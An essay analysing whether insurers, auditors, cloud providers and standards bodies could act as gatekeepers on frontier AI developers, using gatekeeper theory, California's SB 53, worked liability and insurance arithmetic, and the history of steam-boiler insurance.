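# Insurers, auditors, cloud providers and standards bodies as gatekeepers in AI governance

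## Four industries and the intermediary role they seek

In the study of regulation, a gatekeeper is a private party that can block a company's misconduct by refusing an approval or service the company needs before it can act. A regulatory intermediary is a private body that helps a regulator apply its rules to a company by checking, certifying, reporting or interpreting. The roles often overlap, but an inspector who only files reports is an intermediary without the power to block anything, and a bank that turns away a customer on its own judgement is a gatekeeper that isn't acting for a regulator.

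Four established industries could fill one or both roles for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Insurers would price the risk of harm, audit firms would verify safety claims, cloud providers would check who rents large amounts of computing power, and standards bodies would write the technical rules. Some people in these industries want the job, while in other cases lawmakers or campaigners have offered it to them. They would stand between AI companies and the state but be paid largely by the companies they check, so it matters a good deal how each industry earns its income.

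### The auditor's signature

The auditor of a listed company is the familiar example of a private gatekeeper between a company and its investors. A company that sells shares to the US public must file financial statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002) describes an auditor as an independent certified public accountant who examines the statements prepared by a company's management. A listed company needs that accountant's sign-off before it can release its annual report, as Van Loo (2020) points out in *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms that police other firms.

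A company's own board usually chooses its auditor. In New Zealand, according to the Financial Markets Authority's (FMA) *Investors' guide to auditing*, the board appoints the auditor and the company pays, though professional standards require the auditor to stay independent. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, but does not test every transaction and cannot catch every fraud. In the United States, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*. An AI audit regime that copied the signed opinion but not the independence rules and inspections would be much weaker than financial auditing.

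### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) gave the idea its standard form. He asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor profit most from it, but who could have prevented it. His term "gatekeeper liability" covers private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, the state threatens an accountant with damages or sanctions, and the accountant refuses dishonest clients to avoid them. The threat can work even when the client cannot be deterred, for instance because it could never pay the damages.

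Kraakman did not think this was always a good idea, and he set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or inadequate.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
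- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

He also counted the cost to innocent customers, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more expensive.

Frontier AI plausibly meets the condition about penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier models, imposes its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passage, according to the bill analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The reduced maximum is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. Lawsuits could cost far more, but no company can pay damages that exceed its assets.

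The condition about alternatives is harder to satisfy. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and nothing in the order stopped Facebook from switching to another auditor. Van Loo argues that this freedom to retaliate weakens traditional gatekeepers, and that a firm controlling access to a market is stronger because other companies cannot easily do without it.

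Detection is a separate difficulty. Zittrain summarises Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities but are not strictly gatekeepers, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its conduct. A cloud provider that checks a customer's identity acts as a bouncer. An auditor who spends months inside a developer is closer to a chaperone. Judging whether a model is dangerous seems to need a chaperone's knowledge, but the cloud provider, which can refuse service most abruptly, mostly has only the knowledge of a bouncer.

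*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (Partnoy, 2001) questions some scholars' view that liability is hardly necessary because gatekeepers that approve bad clients ruin their own reputations. A company selling shares and the bankers and accountants it hires all weigh money now against a loss of trust later. If concern for reputation does not keep the company honest, there is little reason to expect it to keep the others honest. Partnoy argues that regulation can make matters worse by creating a "regulatory licence", because a signature that companies must buy by law keeps its value even as the signer's reputation decays. He proposed making gatekeepers pay an agreed share of any fraud damages, such as ten per cent, even if they had been careful. A mandatory AI audit would create such a licence, and a legislature would have to decide whether to make auditors liable for a share of the damages.

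### Rule-maker, intermediary and target

Kraakman's theory is about refusal, but *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a broader model that includes parties who help a regulator but may be unable to stop anyone. The model adds an intermediary to the usual relationship between rule-maker and rule-taker, forming a chain of regulator, intermediary and target. For listed companies, these are the SEC, the audit firm and the company. The chain can be longer, as when the PCAOB inspects the audit firm.

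Regulators use intermediaries to provide what they lack. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal list operational capacity (people in the field with access to the regulated party), expertise, independence and legitimacy. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration relies on private auditors to monitor food imports because it has too few inspectors.

Private intermediaries appeal in AI governance because they could supply scarce expertise and adapt quickly. Testing a frontier model takes specialists who are in short supply and whom developers also want to hire. California assigned its Office of Emergency Services, an agency built for disasters, to receive safety incident reports and confidential summaries, written by developers, of the risks from models in internal use. An outside assessor could supply the technical judgement at the developer's expense. A private body can also revise its test criteria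 without waiting for a legislature. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and sees mandated transparency as the right starting point.

But the private sector was also short of people. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required third-party audits starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the delay would give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

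A regulator that cannot test a model will also struggle to tell a good tester from a bad one. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal describe several ways one party can come to dominate another, which they call capture. A company can capture its intermediary, most easily when it pays the fee and can choose among competitors. An intermediary can capture the regulator, because it knows more and the regulator relies on its advice when revising the rules. In their example, inspection firms prefer checking documents to visiting sites because paperwork is cheaper and more consistent, so they urge regulators to write rules that documents can satisfy. A regulator can also dominate the intermediary, or bring one in mainly to create an illusion of action. A shortage of staff makes intermediaries attractive to regulators, but it also makes most of these failures harder to notice.

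### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large damage from one AI-related event. SB 53 contains a precise version, and the public archive AGORA carries the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In the incident, the model must have done one of the following:

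- provided "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available in similar form from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The numerical thresholds are a political choice, and the committee's analysis of an earlier draft gave the human threshold as 100 people.

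Most AI losses that reach insurers and courts today involve chatbot errors, biased decisions or copyright claims. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million, saying that false AI-generated search results had cost it $24 million in sales in 2024. The claim is about a ninth of California's property threshold and involves no weapon, autonomous crime or escape from control. Even many such errors together would not count as a catastrophe under the act, because the damage must come from a single incident.

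This matters for incentives because an industry can profit from everyday AI losses without addressing catastrophic ones. Riedenstein reports that advisers are urging companies to take precautions that include a live inventory of AI systems, audit trails, bias testing and human control of important decisions. These are sensible, and human control may help more widely, but none of them would reveal whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

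### What the four industries sell

| Industry | Main firms or bodies | What they sell | Who pays | Power over an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | AIG, W. R. Berkley, the Lloyd's market; reinsurers such as Munich Re | A promise to pay for specified losses, up to a limit | The policyholder | Refusing cover, or attaching conditions |
| Audit firms | Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC; specialist AI evaluators | Assurance, a reported conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria | Usually the company under audit | Withholding a clean report |
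| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; smaller rivals such as CoreWeave | Rented computing power | The developer | Refusing or cutting off computing power |
| Standards bodies | ISO and IEC worldwide; CEN and CENELEC in Europe | Technical standards, through membership and document sales | Members, buyers, and employers of the experts who draft | Defining what counts as compliance |

An insurer's refusal to cover a developer matters only if the developer needs insurance. SB 53 does not require it, and a rich developer can cover its own losses. The insurer would become a true gatekeeper if a law, a lender or a large customer required proof of insurance.

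Audit firms have a similar problem. An auditor can stop a listed company by withholding a signature because the SEC requires one. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to summarise how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require outside approval before a model goes on sale. Auditors also need criteria to audit against. Until someone defines an adequate test for dangerous capabilities, a firm can confirm little more than that a developer followed its own procedures.

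Cutting off computing power would be the most forceful of these sanctions, since it stops training and service at once, but it is also the most awkward to use. The powerful enforcers Van Loo describes are usually customers, or at least crucial partners, of the firms they police, whereas a cloud provider sells to the developer and loses revenue when it refuses. The provider keeps some leverage because moving a large training run is harder than changing auditors. Still, Amazon and Google have invested in the developer Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google trains its own frontier models. Know-your-customer proposals would require providers to verify who is renting computing power and sometimes to report very large use, so some companies would be policing firms they have invested in and firms they compete with.

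Most standards bodies are non-profits. Committees of experts draft the standards, and these experts often work for companies that will have to meet them. The bodies don't turn anyone away themselves, and their power comes from laws that refer to their standards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which leaves them considerable freedom. European law goes further by presuming that a product that meets a harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

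### Asking for a role, receiving one and refusing one

All four industries have some connection with AI safety, but not all of them are seeking to act as intermediaries. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that much depends on who selects an intermediary and how.

An industry seeks a role when its firms or trade associations lobby for one or offer their services to a regulator. This suggests that they expect to gain income or influence, but it doesn't show that they would accept liability for their mistakes.

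Lawmakers and advocates can also give an industry a role it never requested, or take one away. Legislators dropped SB 53's audit requirement when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois included annual independent audits in its own frontier AI law in 2026. Advocates have been especially willing to propose roles for insurers. Riedenstein describes a paper in which the trade association techUK argues that insurers would charge lower premiums for safer systems, which would reward developers for safety.

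Insurers were meanwhile backing away from some of the risk. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Riedenstein hopes such refusals might push companies towards better safety practice, but they also remove the insurer's own stake in the outcome.

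The test for each industry is whether it earns more when catastrophe becomes less likely. Demand for its safety services is a poor measure of this. An audit firm gains from a law that makes audits compulsory even if the audits change nothing, and a frightening incident may bring it more business than a decade without one. An insurer gains from fewer catastrophes only if its policies would have covered the losses.

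## What economic theory predicts about their incentives

A company spends money on safety until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. It counts only the losses it would bear itself, which may be a small fraction of the harm. An insurer, auditor or cloud provider makes the same kind of calculation when deciding how hard to press the company on safety. An economist predicts how strict each will be by comparing what it would lose in a disaster with what it would lose by being strict.

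### Insurers and the policy limit

Suppose a frontier developer with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $500 million a year to $250 million, so society would gain $250 million a year by spending $50 million.

The developer would gain much less. Courts could award the full $500 billion, but victims could collect only $10 billion, so cutting the yearly chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points is worth $5 million to the developer. It will therefore turn down the measure, which costs $50 million. Legal scholars call a company that cannot pay the damages it may cause judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives such a company too little reason to take care.

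An insurer does not necessarily improve matters. It pays no more than its policy limit, and if that limit is $1 billion, halving the risk saves it $0.5 million a year.

| Party | Most it could lose | Yearly value of halving the risk | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| Developer | $10 billion | $5 million | No |
| Insurer with a $1 billion limit | $1 billion | $0.5 million | No |
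| Insurers covering $200 billion together | $200 billion | $100 million | Yes |

Each value is 0.0005 multiplied by the sum the party could lose. An insurer can lose no more than its coverage limit, so harm beyond that limit does not increase its interest in the measure. The insurer with $1 billion at stake has the same $0.5 million interest whether the harm would be $5 billion or $5 trillion. Insurers would have to cover $100 billion for avoided claims to repay the cost of the measure.

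Nobody sells that much cover to one company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that the most cover one company can buy is about $20 billion, with the largest single policies in the low billions. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance market, which did not fund the research.) With $20 billion of cover, halving the risk is worth $10 million a year to the insurers, a fifth of what it costs to do so. The $200 billion in the table would tie up almost a fifth of the $1.1 trillion in surplus that Trout reports for all US property and casualty insurers.

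The gap is wider for measures that would make a disaster less severe rather than less likely. As an essay on AI liability in Noema points out, once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care about further harm. A measure that cut the harm from $500 billion to $50 billion would be worth $450 million a year to society. But the developer would gain nothing from the measure because it would go bankrupt either way, and the insurer would still pay its $1 billion.

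The example leaves out the future profits that a developer's owners could lose along with its present assets. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth that much, halving the chance of one is worth $150 million a year to its owners, so they should buy the measure without prompting from an insurer. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the desire to keep a company alive can raise care above the efficient level if lawsuits are the main threat to it. If commercial failure is the main threat, care falls below even the level that judgment-proofness alone would produce, because spending on safety makes failure more likely. Trout thinks AI start-ups mostly worry about falling behind their rivals.

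Trout also concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness isn't the main distortion in frontier AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay $20 billion, although many start-ups could not. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and his gut feeling is that they wouldn't. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly what insurers could cover. Even the four large companies might be judgment-proof against a $500 billion loss, so his conclusion is weaker for the worst disasters than for insurable ones.

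Trout puts more weight on the race for market share and on safety research that rivals can copy. A developer pays the whole cost of such research but gets only part of the benefit. A post from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, favours putting liability at the centre of AI governance but likewise warns that liability alone cannot solve this problem.

### Moral hazard and losses that arrive together

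Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a smaller accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $800 million in damages. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $4 million a year to an uninsured developer, but nothing to one with a $1 billion policy at a fixed premium.

The insurer can restore part of the developer's incentive with a deductible. If the developer must pay the first $80 million of any loss, the precaution is worth $0.4 million to it. A $4 million premium discount for taking the precaution would restore the full incentive, but the insurer must be able to verify that the developer took it.

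A $1 billion policy does less harm to incentives in the $500 billion case. The developer would lose everything with or without the policy, so being insured doesn't make it more careless. Its owners also have little reason to buy the policy, since the payout would go to victims and leave the owners with nothing. Trout therefore thinks that judgment-proof companies will buy such policies only if the law requires it. Requiring insurance also does little if the company isn't liable to victims. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

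Part of the reason insurers don't offer higher limits is the way losses combine. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a $10 million limit and a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will very rarely exceed $200 million, and the insurer can manage with modest capital.

Now suppose all 1,000 clients depend on the same AI model, so that if it fails, they all make claims at once. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. It needs access to fifty times as much money as before. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, the insurer has to collect $500 million a year on top of the $100 million for expected claims. If it has only $1 billion, it must cut each client's limit to $1 million, which reduces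 its financial interest in each client's safety.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, note that insurers can spread hurricane risk over several regions, but cyber risk is harder to spread because companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. They expect the small number of general-purpose AI models to create the same problem, leading insurers to exclude some AI losses or cap how much cover they sell. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), already describes the industry as regulating "by withdrawal".

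Insurers charge more when they are uncertain about a risk. They told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, and he doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million. If the true risk is 0.1%, that premium is 60 to 100 times the expected claim. This qualifies the arithmetic in the table, because a safety measure that reassured the insurer might earn a discount much larger than the fall in expected claims. But even a discount equal to the entire premium on a $300 million policy, $18–30 million, wouldn't cover the cost of the $50 million measure.

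### The dispute over regulation by insurance

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. A condensed version published by the Cato Institute gives their reasons. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs and take customers from its rivals. After selling a policy, the insurer gains from every loss its client avoids. An insurer also collects information on risk as part of its ordinary business, while government inspectors see only a small sample of what companies do and courts hear only what the parties bring them.

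Ben-Shahar and Logue compare a well-designed premium to a tax on risk. A regulator has to decide whether everyone must adopt a precaution, but an insurer can put a price on it and let each client choose. Insurers can also act for people who would not organise themselves. A hidden transmitter in one car also deters thieves from stealing others, so owners buy fewer transmitters than would be best for society. An insurer that covers many cars benefits from this wider deterrence, and auto insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting a transmitter.

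Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, reject most of this in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but regard this as limiting a problem that insurance itself creates. In the example of the $800 million accident, suppose a developer would spend $4 million a year on precautions if uninsured, nothing if insured but unsupervised, and $3 million if insured and supervised by the insurer. Ben-Shahar and Logue can credit the insurer with adding $3 million of precautions. Abraham and Schwarcz would say that the policy has reduced precautions by $1 million, because the right comparison is with a developer that has no insurance.

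They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention. As Trout summarises their point, an insurer can pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a rival that charges a lower premium.

Avraham and Porat are more critical of insurers in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They say insurers often shift losses instead of preventing them, for example by denying claims or coaching clients to defeat lawsuits. Insurers as a group also need some risk to remain, or nobody would buy insurance. Avraham and Porat make an exception for extreme losses that strike many clients at once, since these could bankrupt insurers. Much of what worries people about AI falls under this exception, but an insurer can protect its solvency more cheaply by excluding such losses from coverage than by preventing them.

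Trout's framework partly reconciles the two camps. Under it, insurance can reduce harm overall only if companies were taking too little care before they bought it. He expects little benefit for ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. He sees much more room for improvement with catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, because the market gives companies little reason to prevent them.

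In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, doubt that insurers would use that room in AI, for several reasons. Companies need not report most AI incidents, so insurers will lack loss data. Few insurers employ people who could assess an AI system, and clients may switch to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Experts do not agree on which safeguards work. Insurers would therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, as they mostly do for cyber cover, and spending more on safety would not lower a developer's premium. Insurers might still cut their own losses by sending in lawyers early to keep damaging findings out of court.

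In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that every new risk starts without loss data. Insurers can hire people to attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. He adds that even a crude premium rises with the scale of a company's business, so it discourages reckless expansion even if it does not reward careful engineering.

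The cost of premiums looks unlikely to slow AI development much. A $2 billion policy with an annual premium of 10% of the limit would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, by an estimate Trout cites, so the premium would have added about 4% to that spending. A company that believes it is competing for a market worth trillions is unlikely to slow down much over such an increase. On whether insurers reward careful engineering, Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger argument so far, because Trout mostly describes what insurers could do with better monitoring.

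Trout doesn't expect good results from the market as it stands, however. His proposal depends on several conditions:

- The law holds developers clearly liable for catastrophic harm, preferably without proof of negligence. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by helping clients dispute fault, and an insurer with a monopoly may even prefer low industry standards, because courts judge negligence against them.
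- A few leading developers must each carry cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, including weapons-related harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers would normally exclude both.
- Developers may not meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft have captives, and a captive would have neither the independence nor the motive to challenge its owner.
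- One specialised, financially strong insurer covers the group. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Failing that, the government could make existing insurers form a joint pool, as happened with nuclear power.

He contrasts this with a broad mandate that would make many companies buy about $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete for the business, keep their checks light and wait for loss data to accumulate, while the largest developers insured themselves.

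Under the better mandate, a $2 billion limit still gives the insurer a financial interest of only $1 million a year in the $50 million measure. But if the law requires cover and only one insurer sells it, a developer cannot go elsewhere, and the insurer can demand a precaution without paying for it. The insurer would then be a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, with much more power than its financial stake alone would give it.

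A mutual has a different reason to act, since the companies that own it would also pay for the precautions. Trout argues that a disaster at one developer would hurt all of them, as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt nuclear power. If a disaster cut the value of each of four rivals by $50 billion, halving the risk would be worth $100 million a year to the four combined, twice the cost of the measure. This gives them a motive to police each other regardless of the policy limit. But they might also use the mutual to protect their shared reputation by hiding bad news, so it would need the reporting rules that Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all support.

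### Auditors and the chance of exposure

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it and risk losing the client, or soften the report and keep the business. A firm that cares only about money has an incentive to soften the report when the profit from keeping the client exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by what the damage to its reputation would cost.

Suppose the client is worth $5 million in profit and a scandal would cost the audit firm $200 million in lost business. With a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $2 million, so leniency leaves the firm $3 million ahead. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $20 million, and the firm does better by reporting the problem, as it does whenever the chance of exposure is above 2.5%.

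The threat of exposure disciplines auditors less when the risk is catastrophic. Users soon notice when a chatbot gives the wrong prices, so an auditor who overlooked the fault may well be found out. But a poor test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may never come to light unless someone builds one. If the only likely route to exposure is a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the auditor's expected loss from leniency is only $200,000 a year. Without inspections or whistleblowers, auditors therefore have the least reason to be honest about the rarest and worst risks.

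The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that large audit firms have more reason to be honest, because a scandal over one client can drive away many others. A specialist AI evaluator worth $20 million cannot lose $200 million, so leniency toward the same $5 million client is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 25%. The evaluator is judgment-proof in much the same way as a small developer. But a large firm may sell the client consulting as well as the audit. If that raises the profit at stake to $30 million, leniency is profitable at any chance below 15%, so size helps less when the firm does a lot of other business with the client.

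A legislature can make leniency less attractive to gatekeepers. Government inspectors and protected whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, and liability raises the loss. If a public body chooses and pays the auditor, the developer can't reward leniency with repeat business. Economists tested this idea on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Partnoy's proposal to charge gatekeepers a fixed share of damages works less well for catastrophes, because liability deters audit firms, like insurers, only up to the amount they can pay. Ten per cent of $500 billion in damages is $50 billion, which would ruin any audit firm.

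### Cloud providers as sellers and part-owners

Suppose a frontier developer spends $3 billion a year with a cloud provider that earns a 30% profit margin and owns a $20 billion stake in the developer. If cutting off service reduced the value of that stake by a fifth, the provider would lose $4 billion on it, plus $900 million a year in profit. In return, the provider would avoid any liability, fines and bad publicity from serving the developer, but that benefit may be close to zero unless the law makes providers responsible for what their customers do.

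The shares give the provider some reason to care about safety. If a catastrophe would make its $20 billion stake worthless, halving a 0.1% annual risk is worth $10 million a year to the provider. That is twice what it is worth to the developer, counting only the developer's $10 billion in assets, and twenty times what it is worth to the insurer with a $1 billion limit. But the provider cannot lose more than its stake, and the stake also grows when the developer releases products quickly and wins customers. Such an investor will want to prevent disasters as long as prevention does not slow the developer much.

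Judging by these sums, providers will probably be much stricter with strangers than with their largest customers. Turning away an unknown renter over a doubtful identity document might cost a provider a few thousand dollars in profit. Such identity checks could help against a criminal group trying to rent chips under a false name, but they do little about a well-known developer that is careless with its own models, because the provider already knows who that customer is.

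A provider that refuses a customer on its own also has to consider whether a rival would accept the same job. If one does, the provider loses the revenue without preventing the work. It may therefore prefer a binding rule for all providers over a voluntary policy of its own.

Large providers have another reason to accept such a rule, because it would burden smaller rivals more. Suppose a system for checking identities and reporting heavy use costs $20 million a year, whatever the provider's size. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in cloud sales and 10% for one with $200 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A large provider could gain from the rule despite the expense, as long as the rule doesn't also make it liable for its customers' conduct. Large providers would probably accept identity checks with a high fixed cost fairly readily, but resist liability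 or any duty to judge whether a customer's model is safe.

### Standards bodies and the appeal of management rules

A standards body that relies on sales of its documents has a reason to write ones that many organisations will buy. If 50,000 organisations each bought a $200 guide to managing AI, the body would receive $10 million. A standard that set the level of biological capability at which a developer must stop training might interest five companies and, at the same price, bring in $1,000. This difference can matter even if no one on the committee thinks about sales, because the organisation decides which projects to support.

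Employers pay the experts who draft the standards, so the companies with the most at stake can send the most people. If serious participation costs $200,000 a year, a developer will pay that to influence a rule that could cost it $50 million. A small charity might have to cut a staff position to cover the same expense. A committee that works by consensus finds it hard to adopt a rule that several industry experts oppose, even if those experts are sincere and know the technology best.

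Both pressures favour rules about management process. Such a rule might require a company to appoint a responsible manager, assess its risks, keep records and review them each year. Rival companies can agree to this without revealing trade secrets or conceding that one of their models is unsafe. The rule suits a bank as well as an AI laboratory, and it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. Certifiers can check the records fairly cheaply, which fits the preference for paperwork that Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal described among inspection firms.

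Standards bodies also have good technical reasons to write process rules. Nobody can set a sound numerical limit on a danger that scientists cannot yet measure well, and a duty to record who may stop a release could matter a great deal in a crisis. But a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The standards body loses little if that happens, since it usually pays none of the damages and may sell more copies of the standard afterwards.

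### Stigler, Yandle and the politics of new rules

Industries respond to rules, but they also lobby over what the rules will be. The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies while costing each member of the public a few cents, so the companies organise and the public mostly doesn't notice. Stigler thought industries would ask the state for subsidies, barriers to new competitors, help against substitute products and control over prices.

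His theory predicts that audit firms will seek compulsory audits and a licence that keeps newcomers out. Large cloud providers will accept paperwork that smaller ones struggle to afford, and standards bodies will want laws that refer to their documents. Insurers should favour compulsory insurance, particularly if it comes with low coverage limits, broad exclusions and a government promise to pay for the largest losses. Those terms would remove the exposure to large losses that gives insurers a reason to prevent catastrophe.

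Scholars disagree about how much influence insurers have. Avraham and Porat suspect that insurers support limits on lawsuits partly because a riskier world sustains demand for insurance. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that a study of US limits on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that insurance lobbying had a large effect. Under Stigler's theory, the four industries could also lose. AI developers are few, rich and well organised, so they may defeat an audit law that audit firms want.

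*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, explains why some self-serving rules win public support. In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, welcomed the laws because legal sellers couldn't compete with them that day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups by supporting the laws.

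In AI policy, safety campaigners would be the Baptists. Audit firms and large cloud providers could be the bootleggers, whether or not they share the campaigners' concerns. Yandle's account suggests examining a law's details, because campaigners tend to care most about whether it passes, while companies care about who may perform the audits and what happens to an auditor who gets one wrong. A proposal backed by both groups should be more likely to pass than one backed only by campaigners. Compulsory audits by licensed firms would therefore have better prospects than strict liability for those firms, although liability may do more for safety.

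A shared interest does not make a rule bad. US auto insurers, who expected to save money on injury claims, lobbied to make airbags compulsory, and airbags do save lives. Trout cites a later article by Yandle and Robert Kneuper on this lobbying.

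## Historical cases of insurers, auditors and certifiers

The history of older industries provides a check on this arithmetic. Insurers have inspected boilers since the 1850s and reactors since the 1950s, and audit firms and product certifiers also have long records. The same questions apply to each: who paid the gatekeeper, what it could see, what it stood to lose, how rates of accidents or fraud changed, and what the industry asked of government.

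Histories like these are weak evidence, though. Boiler insurance is famous because it seems to have worked, and the audit firm Arthur Andersen because it collapsed, but hardly anyone writes about certifiers with middling results. Boiler insurance, which has the best record, also dealt with frequent failures. In 1866 a boiler exploded in the United States about every four days, so an insurer could soon learn which precautions worked. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose each of ten developers has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a gatekeeper halves that chance. The probability of no catastrophe in ten years is about 90% without the gatekeeper and 95% with it, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the gatekeeper had reduced the risk.

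### Steam boilers

*Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial history, reports that a British association of steam users in Manchester offered boiler inspections but paid nothing if a boiler blew up. The Vulcan company added an insurance policy to the inspections in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, which now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, the idea came from a discussion club whose members reasoned that insurance would give owners a motive to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality. This account flatters the company, but the early records do show a lot of inspecting.

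HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023) reprints Hartford's report for January 1871. The company's inspectors made 522 visits that month and examined 1,030 boilers, though they looked inside only 363 and tested 106 under water pressure. They found 431 defects and regarded 163 as dangerous, including 25 fractures and 14 burned plates. That was about one dangerous defect for every six boilers, and the owner could repair each one before the boiler exploded.

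The owner paid for all this through the premium. Hartford lost money when an insured boiler exploded, and it could cover the losses because an explosion might wreck a factory but not a city. Its financial stake was therefore much closer to the full damage than any insurer's stake in an AI catastrophe would be. Nineteenth-century employers seldom owed injured workers much, so the policies mainly covered property, but precautions that protected a building usually protected the people in it too.

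Hartford's accident figures are less impressive than they look. In April 1869 Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* carried a company report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in Hartford's care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. But one explosion every four days nationwide is about 90 a year. If the country had 50,000 boilers, an average group of 2,500 would have four or five explosions a year and none in about two months out of three. Hartford could also refuse to insure bad boilers, and owners who invited inspection were probably more careful already.

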